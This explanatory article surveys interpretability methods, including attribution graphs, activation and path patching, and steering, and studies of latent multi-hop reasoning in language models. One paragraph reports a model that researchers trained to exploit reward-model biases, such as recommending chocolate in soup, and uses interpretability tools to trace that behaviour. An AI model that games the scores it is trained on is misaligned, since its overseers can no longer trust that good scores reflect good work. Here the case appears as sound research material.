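The result can depend on which range of layers is chosen. In the acronym example, the "Analytics" features affect the output mostly through features in layer 13 and later. If the range includes those layers, constrained patching stops the later features from responding, and the measured effect shrinks. Ameisen and colleagues typically try several ranges and use the one with the largest effect, which makes a positive result more likely. But Lindsey and colleagues choose their labels and supernodes before they measure the effects, so they can't regroup features to fit the results.

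The researchers also choose the strength of an intervention by experiment. Setting features to zero often isn't enough to change the output, so they usually reverse them or go further. Reversing "say _A", which contains only one feature, had little effect on the acronym, but an effect appeared when they set M to −5. They suspect they need such strong interventions because their features capture only part of each mechanism.

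Even a successful intervention may confirm only the broad structure of a graph. For the sum 36 + 59, the model computes the last digit and the rough size on separate paths. Suppressing the features for the final 6 changed the answer from 95 to 98, so only the last digit was wrong, as expected. The graph was enough to predict which part of the answer would change, but not the new digit. Doubling the remaining digit doesn't reliably give the new one. It would explain the 8, from 9 + 9, but suppressing the final 9 produced 91 instead of the 92 expected from 6 + 6.

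The *circuit-tracer* library from Hanna and colleagues allows similar experiments on open-weight models with up to 27 billion parameters.

### Necessity, sufficiency and control

Suppose a model completes "The currency of the country containing Kyoto is the" with "yen", and its graph includes a "Japan" step. Researchers can test the step in three ways:

- **Necessity:** does removing "Japan" break the answer?
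- **Sufficiency:** does putting "Mexico" in its place produce "peso"?
- **Control:** does an unrelated change of equal size do neither?

The table gives invented results for three models, each of which normally assigns 80% to "yen" and 1% to "peso".

| | "Japan" removed | "Mexico" in its place | Unrelated change of equal size |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Model A | yen 12% | peso 70% | yen 78%, peso 1% |
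| Model B | yen 74% | peso 60% | yen 78%, peso 1% |
| Model C | yen 15% | peso 3% | yen 17%, peso 2% |

The results for model A are what we'd expect if it derives the answer through "Japan". Model B passes the sufficiency test but fails the necessity test. It may have a memorised link between Kyoto and the yen that supplies the answer when "Japan" is missing. Alternatively, the "Mexico" features may promote "peso" directly, in which case passing the sufficiency test is weak evidence about how the model normally uses "Japan". Model C fails the control because an unrelated change does nearly as much damage as removing "Japan". Without the control, researchers would have concluded that the model relies on "Japan".

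When removing a step doesn't change the model's answer, this is only weak evidence that the model didn't use the step, because the model may have a second route to the same answer. Lindsey and colleagues found parallel mechanisms on almost every prompt they investigated. Some components also become more active when researchers disable others. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) cites a study in which such backups made up for about 70% of a disabled component's contribution, so removing the component would reveal only about 30% of what it normally does.

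Researchers often intervene on random features as a control. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) found that setting random active features to zero sometimes made a model's answers worse, but amplifying random features didn't improve them. An intervention is much more likely to break an answer by accident than to produce a particular new one. A successful replacement, such as replacing Texas with California to make Claude 3.5 Haiku answer "Sacramento", is therefore usually more informative than a successful removal.

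The apparent size of an intervention's effect also depends on how researchers score the output. Adding 2 to a token's logit raises its probability from 1% to about 7%, but from 30% to about 76%. Heimersheim and Nanda generally prefer the logit difference, which is the logit of the correct answer minus that of a wrong one. This measure can also mislead, because a change that damages the model indiscriminately may lower the logit of whichever answer was ahead. They recommend comparing several measures.

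Recording only the model's top answer can exaggerate the importance of one step, because a weak contributor can decide between two answers without being the main reason for either. Lindsey and colleagues studied a model that other researchers had trained to exploit known biases in reward models, which score responses during training. One of these biases favoured chocolate in recipes, and the model answered "Chocolate" when asked for the best ingredient to put in a soup. In the graph, features representing the biases contributed only weakly to this answer, less than other paths did, but steering against them changed the answer to "vegetables".

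### Activation patching

Activation patching replaces an activation with one from a run on another prompt. It can be applied to the model's own components, whereas interventions on features require a dictionary. Researchers may replace the whole residual stream at one position and layer, or only the output of a single attention head.

The choice of prompts determines what the experiment can detect. Heimersheim and Nanda give the example of a model that completes "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome". Replacement activations from "The Louvre is in" can locate the parts of the model that handle the landmark, while activations from an Italian version of the original sentence can locate the parts that record the language. Information that the two prompts share stays the same, so any component that handles only that information will appear irrelevant.

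The direction of the patch also matters. Replacing activations in the run that gives the correct answer with those from a different prompt tests whether the originals were necessary. Putting activations from the correct run into the other run tests whether they are sufficient to restore the answer. If an answer depends on two components together, disrupting either one breaks it, but restoring only one doesn't bring it back. If either component is enough by itself, restoring one brings the answer back, but disrupting one has no effect. Researchers who patch in only one direction can therefore miss components that matter.

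Patching can also show that a model doesn't use information that a probe can read. In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui (2026) found several models in which a probe could predict the coming rhyme from the end of a line, but replacing the activation there had almost no effect. A successful patch shows where the relevant information is but doesn't isolate it, because a residual stream vector carries everything that distinguishes the two prompts at that point.

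### Steering with a difference of means

Researchers can get closer to a single concept by averaging over many prompts. They take one group of prompts with a property and another group without it, and calculate

v = mean activation in the first group − mean activation in the second group

They then steer a run on a new prompt by adding a multiple of v.

Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026), in *What's the plan?*, use this method to steer towards different rhymes. They add 1.5 times v at only one token. The natural multiple, 1, often works, but they found that slightly larger multiples gave more consistent results. They think the larger multiples compensate for imprecision in v.

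Averaging removes incidental details of individual prompts, but not differences shared by a whole group. If the prompts about Japan were more formal than those about Mexico, v would also include that difference in formality. A successful result shows that the model's output responds to v at that token and layer. It is weaker evidence that the model relies on v at its usual strength, especially when the test uses a large multiple of v.

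### Following the effect along one path

Changing a component normally affects everything that comes after it. Path patching restricts the change to chosen connections. Suppose a simplified model has two layers, f₀ and f₁, and each adds its result to the residual stream:

output = x + f₀(x) + f₁(x + f₀(x))

The input x appears four times because it can reach the output by four paths. To test the path through both layers, researchers use the input x′ from another prompt only where it reaches f₁ through f₀:

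patched output = x + f₀(x) + f₁(x + f₀(x′))

If this intervention changes the answer, the path through both layers matters. The method can also show whether one component affects the output through another, or affects it directly while the other only strengthens the signal. Ordinary activation patching gives the same result in both cases.

Path patching can also measure how much of a behaviour an explanation leaves out. In *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching*, Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues (2023) tested the standard explanation of induction heads in a two-layer model without MLPs. They kept the paths the explanation treats as important and fed unrelated text into the others. The explanation accounted for only 28% of the heads' effect on the model's prediction error. Adding some paths that carry information about the same few tokens raised this to 49%.

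In a direct-effect intervention, researchers change one feature and freeze all the others, so the change can reach the output only directly, without passing through other features. Hanna and Ameisen did this for sentences such as "Someone who handles financial records is", where the next word should be "an" because "accountant" comes after it. Freezing the other features made the interventions much less effective, so the direct effect of the "accountant" features on "an" couldn't fully explain the result.

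The same test would help interpret model B in the table. If inserting "Mexico" still produced "peso" with all other features frozen, the model would not need a separate step to look up the currency. If it no longer produced "peso", other features must have carried the effect, although the test alone wouldn't identify which ones.

### When the change is too large

A strong intervention may activate connections that a model never uses on ordinary text. For example, a feature that normally adds 1 to a neuron's input can't activate a neuron that needs 10. If researchers make the feature ten times stronger, the neuron becomes active and may change the answer, even though this connection has no role in how the model normally answers.

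Ameisen and colleagues found signs that such connections may be common. They looked at direct connections between features in their 18-layer model and recorded which pairs were ever active together in about 150 million tokens of text. Even among the strongest positive connections, a significant share linked features that were never active together. The sample may have missed rare cases where both were active, but amplifying a feature could plausibly affect other features through such connections.

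Activation patching reduces the risk because the inserted activation comes from a real run, which is partly why Heimersheim and Nanda recommend it over ablation. Some risk remains because the patched run combines activations from two different prompts. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, report tentative evidence that some ways of corrupting a prompt make models behave abnormally, and suspect that this makes the resulting claims unreliable. An effect that appears near a feature's natural strength is therefore better evidence than one that appears only at several times that strength.

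### How well graphs predict the effects of changes

Ameisen and colleagues also tested their method beyond individual case studies. They took measurements on the 18-layer model, each to answer a different question.

The full replacement model matched the original model's next token on 50% of prompts. These were limited to prompts that the original model completed correctly with less than 80% confidence, which excludes trivial predictions. The figure would probably be higher if easy tokens were included. Matching the next token is also a strict test, because a single error anywhere in the calculation can change the answer, but it doesn't measure faithfulness.

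A second test compared the graph's estimate of one feature's influence on another with the effect of removing the first feature from the original model. Across 20 prompts, the average Spearman correlation was 0.72, where 1 means that the two measures ranked the pairs of features identically. This suggests that graphs indicate well which effects are large. However, the comparison ignored whether each effect was positive or negative, and constrained patching guarantees some of the agreement.

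In the most direct test of mechanistic faithfulness, researchers made the same change in the local replacement model and the original, then compared how their internal states shifted. One layer after the change, the shifts had a cosine similarity of about 0.8, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated ones. The normalised mean squared error was about 0.4, where 0 is a perfect match. Agreement got much worse over later layers. The shifts diverged gradually in direction, but their sizes could become wildly different, more so with larger dictionaries. The researchers suspect that freezing the normalisation denominators causes much of the error in size.

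These results support short sections of a graph more than long chains. They also seem to conflict with the successful interventions in the case studies, as Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge. One reason both can be true is that the case studies use a less demanding test. The researchers usually change a whole supernode and check whether other supernodes become stronger or weaker, whereas the graph predicts a number for every feature at every layer. A graph can get the broad effects right even if many of these numbers are wrong.

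### What the successful cases can tell us

Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave them satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried, though they say this is hard to quantify precisely. Even on those prompts, they explained only a small fraction of what the model was doing. They warn that the published examples are a biased sample and describe them as existence proofs, or evidence that a mechanism operates in at least some contexts.

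The one-quarter figure measures how often the method succeeds, not how often the model reasons in several steps or plans ahead. On the other prompts, the model may have used similar mechanisms that the graph did not show, or it may have done something else. The published cases probably also underrepresent reasoning that depends on how the model selects where to attend, because the graphs leave out how attention patterns form.

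Interventions can show that a step matters on the prompt where researchers found it, but they can't correct for this selection, because testing the same prompt more thoroughly doesn't show how common the step is. To find out, researchers need to choose a set of prompts in advance and count the failures as well as the successes. Birardi and Paulo did this when they tried to redirect the answers for 49 states, and Maar and colleagues did it with 1,050 opening lines of verse from ten rhyme families. Even then, the result applies only to prompts like those in the set. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues make the dataset part of their definition of a behaviour, because a component may do very different things on different kinds of text.

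## An intermediate fact between question and answer: Dallas, Texas, Austin

Lindsey and colleagues introduce their method with the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is". Claude 3.5 Haiku gives "Austin" a probability of 98%. They conclude that the model reaches this answer both in two steps, by way of Texas, and through a shortcut that bypasses Texas. Their evidence is an attribution graph and two sets of interventions, one suppressing parts of the graph and the other replacing Texas with another place.

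### The features and the paths between them

The researchers sorted the main features into six supernodes. Three of these, "Dallas", "state" and "capital", correspond to words in the prompt, although some of their features respond to an idea more than to a word. Four of the "capital" features are most active on that exact word. Another is also active on the Chinese term for a provincial capital, and another on phrases that mean "capital" in several languages, including Turkish and Hindi.

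The "Texas" supernode contains features for various things related to the state, none of them specific to Dallas or Austin. The features in the "say a capital" supernode make the model more likely to output capital cities in general. One of them promotes U.S. state capitals, while another promotes the capitals of countries, even though it is most active on lists of U.S. states and their capitals. The features in the "say Austin" supernode make "Austin" itself more likely.

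The graph connects these groups by the following paths:

- Dallas, with some help from state → Texas
- capital → say a capital
- Texas and say a capital → the output "Austin"
- Texas and say a capital → say Austin → the output "Austin"
- Dallas → say Austin → the output "Austin"

According to the graph, the model identifies the state and registers the request for a capital separately, and the two results together favour "Austin". The direct path from "Dallas" to "say Austin" is the shortcut we would expect to see if the model had memorised a link between the two cities.

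### Suppressing one group at a time

Lindsey and colleagues then multiplied the activations of one group by −2 in the original model. They measured the other groups' activity as a percentage of normal and recorded which tokens became most likely.

| Group suppressed | Effect on the other groups | Most likely outputs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | – | Austin 98% |
| Dallas | Texas and say Austin fall to 0% | Albany 34%, Sacramento 33%, Springfield 3% |
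| Texas | Say Austin falls to 21% | Nothing above 11%; "located" 8%, "not" 7%, Austin 6% |
| Capital | Say a capital and say Austin fall to 5% or less | Texas 66%, "the" 6%, "larger" 3% |
| Say a capital | Say Austin falls to 18% | Texas 76%, "located" 4%, Houston 3%, Austin 1% |
| State | All weaken, to between 41% and 96% | Austin 91% |

Without "Dallas", the model still outputs the capital of a U.S. state, but the wrong one. Without "say a capital", it outputs Texas or a Texan city, but rarely the capital. The two kinds of information therefore seem to be separate, as in the graph, and the model needs both to answer correctly. This is evidence against a version of the recall account in which the model stores the whole sentence with its ending, because damage to a single stored association would probably not produce such different and sensible errors.

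Suppressing the "state" group hardly changes the probability of "Austin", but the odds fall from about 49 to 1 to about 10 to 1. So the group contributes, although the model still answers "Austin" without it on this prompt. That makes sense, since a question about the capital of wherever Dallas is would have few other plausible answers.

The result for "Texas" is harder to interpret. Suppressing "Dallas" reduces the Texas features to zero, and the model predicts other state capitals. Suppressing the Texas features directly leaves "say a capital" about as active as before, yet "Austin" is the only capital among the most likely outputs. One possible reason is that the intervention is strong enough to disturb the model in ways that removing Texas alone would not.

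### Replacing Texas with another place

To find features for another state, Lindsey and colleagues traced the same prompt with "Oakland" in place of "Dallas". The graph had the same shape, with California replacing Texas and "say Sacramento" replacing "say Austin".

They then returned to the Dallas prompt, multiplied the Texas features by −2 and switched on the California features at twice their natural strength. The model answered "Sacramento" with a probability of 97%. They repeated the experiment with features from four similar prompts:

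| City in the other prompt | Features inserted | Strength | Output on the Dallas prompt |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Oakland | California | 2 | Sacramento 97% |
| Savannah | Georgia | 2 | Atlanta 78% |
| Vancouver | British Columbia | 8 | Victoria 92% |
| Shanghai | China | 8 | Beijing 66% |
| Thessaloniki | Byzantine Empire | 8 | Constantinople 93% |

The new answers are specific, so accidental damage is an unlikely explanation. A memorised link with Dallas can't explain them either, since the model is unlikely to have seen text that places Dallas in an empire with its capital at Constantinople. The shortcut from Dallas to Austin also remained, so the inserted features had to overcome it.

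The last three swaps needed four times the strength of the first two. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that features for provinces, countries and empires fit less naturally into a computation the prompt has set up for a U.S. state. If so, the model lacks a fully general procedure for all territories. It may have a procedure for states that works for other territories only when the swap is stronger, or it may have several overlapping procedures.

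### The argument in four premises

The claim that Claude 3.5 Haiku derives "Austin" by way of Texas depends on four premises:

1. Features that mean Texas are active on the prompt.
2. The mention of Dallas causes them to be active.
3. They cause the model to answer "Austin".
4. Later steps use them as a value that could be replaced by another.

It is possible to accept some of these without the rest.

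**Texas features are active.** The evidence is that these features respond to various kinds of text about Texas. The main objection is that people chose the labels. Each feature represents something narrower than the state, and the researchers grouped them because they seemed to serve the same function on this prompt. They also put a feature that responds to landmarks in central Texas in the "say Austin" group, because it strongly promotes that word. Someone else might have called it a Texas feature, which would have moved the line between the intermediate step and the answer.

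Labelling also takes long enough that few people are likely to check it. The LessWrong post *Automated Circuit Interpretation via Probe Prompting* describes spending several days printing out and annotating activations by hand for a graph of this well-known example. In the original study, the researchers at least settled on their labels before they intervened. If they had misread the Texas group or the California group, swapping one for the other probably would not have produced Sacramento. The labels therefore seem accurate enough for the argument, even if they miss a lot of detail.

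**"Dallas" activates the Texas features.** Suppressing "Dallas" eliminated the activity of the Texas features, but this is weaker evidence than it looks because constrained patching can guarantee such an effect. Changing the city in the prompt gives better evidence because it involves no artificial activations. With Oakland, the researchers found California features, and with Savannah they found Georgia features. This comparison doesn't show how information from the word "Dallas" reaches the Texas features, since the graph takes the attention patterns as given.

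**They cause "Austin".** Suppressing the Texas features reduced the probability of "Austin" from 98% to 6%. The obvious objection is the shortcut, which could have produced the right answer without them. The experiment can't settle how much each route matters, again because of the factor of −2. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the Texas route and the shortcut each add 3 to the logit for "Austin", and that effects are proportional to activation:

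| Texas features multiplied by | Texas route | Shortcut | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 (normal) | 3 | 3 | 6 |
| 0 (removed) | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| −2 (as in the experiment) | −6 | 3 | −3 |

The shortcut is as strong as the Texas route, so removing the Texas features would leave half of the support for "Austin", perhaps enough for the model to answer correctly. Multiplying the features by −2 makes that answer very unlikely despite the shortcut. The experiment therefore shows that the Texas features influence the answer, but not that the model would have failed without them. Lindsey and colleagues claim only that two-step reasoning coexists with the shortcut, which the evidence supports.

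**Later steps use the Texas features as a replaceable value.** The five swaps are the best evidence in this case, because if the Texas features were active but played no part in producing "Austin", replacing them with California features would not change the answer to "Sacramento". But the inserted features might promote the new capital directly. In the original graph, the Texas features affect "Austin" both directly and through "say Austin", and the California features may similarly promote "Sacramento" in any context.

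The suppression experiments are a partial reply. When the researchers suppressed "say a capital", the Texas features were still active, but the model output "Texas" much more often than "Austin". So the Texas features don't seem to promote "Austin" strongly on their own. This is not conclusive, because suppressing "say a capital" by a factor of −2 could also have directly made "Austin" less likely.

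A better test would keep the same features and change the question. If the prompt asked for the largest city in the state containing Dallas, inserting the California features should produce "Los Angeles". If it still produced "Sacramento", the features would be promoting a word rather than supplying a state. All five published swaps use prompts of the form "the capital of the (state, province, country or empire) containing (city)". Birardi and Paulo tested far more swaps among the U.S. states, but also asked only for capitals. The premise is therefore well supported for this kind of question and largely untested for others.

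Another example in the same paper suggests that a replacement doesn't always need exaggerated strengths. Claude 3.5 Haiku completes the journal citation "Polymer, 36, 837, 1" with "995", giving the year 1995. Volume 36 of this journal appeared 36 years after 1959, the year before its founding, though the citation gives neither date. The feature for adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9 is active here, as it is in ordinary sums. Lindsey and colleagues multiplied it by −1 and inserted a feature for adding two numbers ending in 9 at its natural strength. The most likely year became 1998, at 67%, and 1995 fell to 18%. The inserted feature supplies part of a calculation rather than a fact such as "Texas", but later steps evidently used its result as expected.

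### A diagnosis that the model doesn't write down

Lindsey and colleagues also looked for an unstated step in a medical question. The prompt describes a 32-year-old woman, 30 weeks pregnant, with severe pain in the upper right abdomen, a mild headache, nausea, blood pressure of 162/98 and slightly raised liver enzymes. The question is which one other symptom to ask her about. Claude 3.5 Haiku's most likely answer is "visual disturbances", followed by "proteinuria" (protein in the urine).

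Both are signs of preeclampsia, a pregnancy disorder that involves high blood pressure and can cause serious complications. The prompt doesn't contain the word "preeclampsia", but some of the model's active features respond most strongly to it. Others respond to the condition's symptoms or to discussions of it. The researchers grouped these features as "preeclampsia".

In the graph, features for the patient's condition activate the preeclampsia group. Pregnancy has the largest effect, followed by blood pressure and then the other symptoms. The preeclampsia group then activates features for five other signs of the disorder, including visual problems and protein in the urine. The model also represents an alternative explanation, disorders of the gallbladder and bile ducts.

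When the researchers multiplied the preeclampsia features by −2, four of the five groups for further signs became inactive, and the fifth fell to 37% of its normal activity. The features for gallbladder and bile duct disorders hardly changed. The model now suggested asking about decreased appetite and explained that the patient might have an inflamed gallbladder. Without the intervention, its explanation had named preeclampsia.

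This case extends the Dallas finding to a question in which the intermediate step isn't a fixed property of one word. The model has to combine several clues to form a hypothesis, and that hypothesis has a competitor. When the researchers suppressed the leading diagnosis, the model asked a new question that fit the second most likely one, so general damage is unlikely to explain the change. However, they didn't insert a different diagnosis, so they did not show, as they did with the states, that replacing the intermediate step produces the matching answer.

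The symptoms were also textbook ones. In two further cases, the graphs contain an unstated diagnosis. In one, features for a bleed around the brain lead to a question about neck stiffness, and in the other, features for meningitis lead to a question about a rash. A fourth case is less clear. A man with swollen ankles has become tired and short of breath over a month, and the model suggests asking about chest pain. Features for heart failure receive input from his symptoms, but features for acute coronary syndrome, a sudden loss of blood flow to the heart, receive very little.

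Asking about chest pain would be a good way to tell those two conditions apart. Lindsey and colleagues could not tell from the graph whether the model chose the question for that reason, or whether several associations with heart disease added up. They report that, in general, the model seems to use many rules of thumb in parallel, some more clinically sound than others. A sensible question is therefore weak evidence that the model had a sound diagnosis in mind when it asked. They warn against relying on such traces in place of medical expertise.

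### The same question in Gemma 2

Claude 3.5 Haiku is proprietary, so outsiders can't repeat these interventions on it, but they can try the same question on open-weight models using the *circuit-tracer* library. According to Anthropic, Michael Hanna and Mateusz Piotrowski developed the library as Anthropic Fellows, mentored by Ameisen and Lindsey, and Decode Research connected it to Neuronpedia.

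Hanna and colleagues designed the library to need only one prompt, whereas earlier software required a dataset and a measure of the behaviour being studied. By default, it traces the ten most likely next tokens, or fewer if a smaller set covers 95% of the probability. The library's PyPI page, *Attribution graphs and circuit tracing for language model interpretability*, lists a tutorial that reproduces findings from the original study and can run on free cloud hardware.

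Neuronpedia offers the same kind of analysis in a web browser. Users can generate graphs, group the features and share the result as a link, or upload graphs made with other software. Anyone who doubts a feature's label can open the graph and read the text that activates the feature. In their joint review, Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues report that people had generated more than 7,000 graphs on the site.

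Hanna and colleagues traced the Dallas prompt in Gemma 2 2B and found features for Texas, and they found features for California in the Oakland version. In their published Dallas graph, all six features in the Texas group are at the token "Dallas", while the features that promote capital cities are at the final token, "is". The model thus seems to identify the state as soon as it processes the city's name.

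They then swapped the two states, as in the original study:

| | Claude 3.5 Haiku | Gemma 2 2B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| "Austin" before the swap | 98% | 44% |
| Texas features multiplied by | −2 | −4 |
| California features multiplied by | 2 | 10 |
| "Sacramento" after the swap | 97% | 30% |
| "Austin" after the swap | 3% at most | 9% |

The main finding held in Gemma, a much weaker model from another company. Gemma represented Texas as an intermediate step, and replacing it with California changed the most likely answer to Sacramento. But the effect was smaller, despite much stronger interventions. After the swap, the second most likely token was "San", at 11%, which could begin the name of a Californian city such as San Francisco. The inserted features may partly have made the model more likely to name any place in California, rather than specifically its capital.

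Some of the difference may come from the method. Hanna and colleagues intervened only in layers 16 to 21, a range chosen to be late enough for all the altered features to take effect. They also used a smaller dictionary, a CLT with 2.5 million features compared with 30 million for Haiku. It may capture less of what Gemma represents about Texas and California, and so require larger changes. Gemma was also much less certain of "Austin" initially, so even a perfect swap might not have made it confident of "Sacramento".

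The published example is inconsistent about the prompt and the type of transcoder. Hanna and colleagues describe the prompt as "Fact: The capital of the state containing Dallas is", but their chart of probabilities gives it as "Fact: The state containing Dallas has its capital in". They also say that they used cross-layer transcoders (CLTs), but the public graph they link to uses per-layer transcoders from Google DeepMind. Neither discrepancy undermines the basic result, but anyone trying to reproduce the exact numbers would need to know which wording and which transcoders produced them.

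In the graph that the joint review describes for the wording in the chart, Gemma first activates Texas features and then "say Austin" features, but shortcuts also run straight from Dallas to Austin. So Claude is not the only model with both routes. The reproduction is not a fully independent check, because Ameisen and Lindsey helped write the paper on the library and the method has the same blind spots in both models. Arora and colleagues, who traced neurons without training a dictionary, also found circuits that lead from a city to its state and then to the capital.

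Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues call attribution graphs "execution traces", because each one records how the model handled a single input. A trace of the Dallas prompt can include the step through Texas, but it can't directly show how the model stores facts about cities and states, or whether the model would take a similar step for a less familiar city.

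## How often models combine two facts without writing down the first

To find out how common the step through Texas is, researchers need many questions with the same structure as the Dallas prompt. They usually build them from a database of facts, each of which links an entity e to another entity e′ by a relation r. If a relation has only one correct answer, or one that is much better known than the rest, we can treat it as a function and write r(e) = e′. A two-hop question asks for

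e₃ = r₂(r₁(e₁))

In the Dallas prompt, e₁ is Dallas, r₁ is "the state containing" and r₂ is "the capital of". The bridge entity, r₁(e₁), is Texas, and e₃ is Austin. A three-hop question applies a third relation to the result, so it has two bridge entities.

### Questions that permit a shortcut

Which country hosted the Summer Olympics in the year Scarlett Johansson was born? She was born in 1984 and that year's Games were in Los Angeles, so the answer is the United States. But a model could also answer correctly without using her birth year, either because its training text often mentions Johansson, an American actress, together with the United States, or because the United States is a common answer to questions about countries.

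For Adele, the British singer born in 1988, the answer to the same question is South Korea. An association with her own country would wrongly lead the model to the United Kingdom, and little text connects her with South Korea. A correct answer to this version is therefore much better evidence that the model worked out the year.

Researchers can exclude shortcuts by searching the training text and dropping any question whose first entity and answer appear together, but developers rarely publish that text. In *Hopping Too Late*, Biran, Gottesman and colleagues (2024) instead tested models on shortened versions of each question. For example, the answer to "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is" is Yoko Ono, John Lennon's spouse. They dropped this question if a model also gave her name for "The spouse of Imagine is" or "The spouse of the performer is". This removed between 10% and 14% of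 their 82,020 questions, depending on the model. The filter probably misses some shortcuts, because the shortened prompts are odd sentences and may not trigger an association that the full wording does.

A stricter approach is to teach the model invented facts. *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2024) describes an experiment that did this by fine-tuning models including Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o. The models could sometimes combine an invented fact with a real one they already knew. They can't have memorised the connection, so this is very good evidence that latent two-hop reasoning happens. But they failed when both facts were invented, even though they could state each one.

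### Testing each hop separately

Yang, Gribovskaya and colleagues looked for signs of both hops inside Llama 2 models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters (*Do Large Language Models Latently Perform Multi-Hop Reasoning?*, 2024). They used 45,595 two-hop prompts of 52 types, such as "The mother of the singer of 'Superstition' is", where the bridge entity is Stevie Wonder.

To test the first hop, the researchers took the residual stream vector at the end of the song's description and converted it to token probabilities, as if it had come from the last layer. Their recall score is the log-probability of the first token of "Stevie Wonder". They then checked whether this score was higher when the description named "Superstition" than when it named a song by someone else, such as "Thriller". At the best layer, the score was higher in 71% of cases for the smallest model and 78% for the largest,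 compared with 50% expected by chance.

For the second hop, they tested whether stronger recall of Stevie Wonder brings the model's answer closer to the one it gives for "The mother of Stevie Wonder is". If p₂ and p₁ are the output probabilities for the two-hop and one-hop prompts, and H is cross-entropy, a measure of mismatch, their consistency score is

C = −½ H(p₂, p₁) − ½ H(p₁, p₂)

They moved the vector x very slightly in the direction that raises the recall score fastest:

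x → x + α ∇recall(x)

A case counted as a success if C began to rise as α increased from zero. At the best layer, this happened in 64% of cases in the smallest model and 61% in the largest, again compared with 50% by chance. So larger models were better at the first hop but not at the second.

In the smallest model, both tests succeeded together in up to 46% of cases, compared with 25% expected by chance. This adds little to the two separate results, because tests that succeeded independently at rates of 71% and 64% would both succeed in about 45% of cases. The 46% figure is therefore not evidence that prompts with a clear first hop also tend to have a clear second hop.

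The rate varied widely between types of question. In the 70-billion-parameter model, 12 of the 52 types passed both tests more than 64% of the time. The 64% figure comes from multiplying the 80% thresholds for the two hops, though Yang and colleagues describe the evidence for these types as present in more than 80% of cases. One type that scored highly in all three models was questions about the national anthem of a country identified only by its president.

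These numbers don't measure how often the models answer correctly. A model can pass both tests and still answer wrongly, and a tiny rise in consistency doesn't mean that the route through the bridge entity determined the output. But the tests cover only one position and one layer at a time, so they may miss reasoning spread across several. Yang and colleagues therefore suggest that their results may be a lower bound.

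### When the first answer arrives too late

Biran and colleagues studied where the two hops take place in six open-weight models with 6.9 to 70 billion parameters. They used Patchscopes, a method that copies a vector from one prompt into a second prompt and lets the model describe it. The second prompt contains short descriptions of Syria, Leonardo DiCaprio and Samsung, followed by a placeholder. The vector replaces the placeholder, and if the model then describes John Lennon, the vector probably encoded him.

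On questions that the models answered correctly, the researchers could read the bridge entity at the end of the first entity's name in 46% to 75% of cases, and the final answer at the end of the prompt in 71% to 86%. The bridge entity generally appeared in an earlier layer than the answer. In Llama 2 13B, which has 40 layers, it appeared at layer 7.7 on average and the answer at layer 16.9. In the layers between, the researchers could usually detect information passing from the earlier position in the prompt to the later one, for example by blocking attention between them and seeing the answer change.

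This order suggests why a model might know two facts and fail to combine them. It can look up the second fact only after it has found the bridge entity, and the remaining layers may not contain that fact. Biran and colleagues tested this with back-patching. They recorded the vector at a later layer, ran the same prompt again, and put the vector into an earlier layer at the same position. The model could then process the later result with layers it had already passed, which is impossible in a normal forward pass.

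Depending on the model and the position, back-patching produced the correct answer for 32% to 66% of the questions where a model had answered each hop correctly when asked separately but got the combination wrong. In the four Llama models, it worked slightly better at the end of the prompt than at the end of the first entity's name.

These figures are generous because the researchers counted a success if any pair of layers worked. A model with 32 layers has 496 such pairs, and with that many tries some correct answers may be luck. Biran and colleagues don't offer back-patching as a practical method, since nobody knows in advance which pair to use. Support for the idea that failures begin with a late first hop is also mixed. The bridge entity appeared later on failed questions in four of the six models, but slightly earlier in the other two.

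### Answers that appear before the bridge entity

In *Layer-Order Inversion*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (January 2026) challenged the idea that models resolve earlier hops in earlier layers. Most of the evidence for this idea came from two-hop questions, so they used MQuAKE, a benchmark with questions of up to four hops. They applied Patchscopes to GPT-J 6B and Llama 3 8B on questions where the model had correctly answered both the whole chain and each individual fact.

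The researchers recorded the earliest layer at which they could read each entity. If a model works through the hops in order, the first bridge entity should appear at an earlier layer than the final answer. The table gives the average layers. The researchers measured the bridge entity at the end of the first entity's name and the answer at the end of the question.

| Hops | Llama 3 8B: first bridge entity | Llama 3 8B: final answer | GPT-J 6B: first bridge entity | GPT-J 6B: final answer |
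| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 4.6 | 10.1 | 4.4 | 8.4 |
| 3 | 4.1 | 4.6 | 3.6 | 5.1 |
| 4 | 5.6 | 4.2 | 5.4 | 9.5 |

For two-hop questions, the first bridge entity appears in an earlier layer than the answer on average in both models. For four-hop questions, the answer appears first on average in Llama 3 but not in GPT-J. Liu and colleagues also compared the layers for each question in Llama 3. The answer appeared in an earlier layer than the first bridge entity in 37% of two-hop questions, despite the opposite order on average, and in 46% of three-hop questions and 70% of four-hop questions.

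Information only moves up the layers, so a model can't derive an answer at layer 4 from a bridge entity that it first represents at layer 5. Either the model got the answer without using the bridge entity, or the bridge entity was already present in a form that Patchscopes couldn't decode.

Patchscopes can miss entities that are present and detect ones that are not. The percentages cover only questions where both entities were readable at some layer, which excludes more than half of the correctly answered two-hop and four-hop questions. Vectors from early layers tend to produce random text, which can include common names such as countries and cities. One chance match is enough to make an entity seem to appear early, and this would exaggerate the effect if the answers to longer questions were more often common names. Liu and colleagues tried to correct for this by discarding the 90% of outputs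 least similar to the question. The inversion for four-hop questions in Llama 3 remained, but under one version of this filter the gap between the averages shrank to less than a fifth of a layer.

They explain the inversion by two kinds of recall. In one, a model recalls facts about an entity as it moves up the layers at a single position, which can produce the usual sequence of hops. In the other, the words so far make certain answers likely, and the model recalls one of these at the end of the question without first finding every bridge entity. Attention in the later layers then picks out whatever is relevant to the answer. They write the probability of a correct answer approximately as

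P(answer) ≈ P(hop-by-hop route) × P(every hop succeeds) + P(direct route) × P(answer given direct route) + other routes

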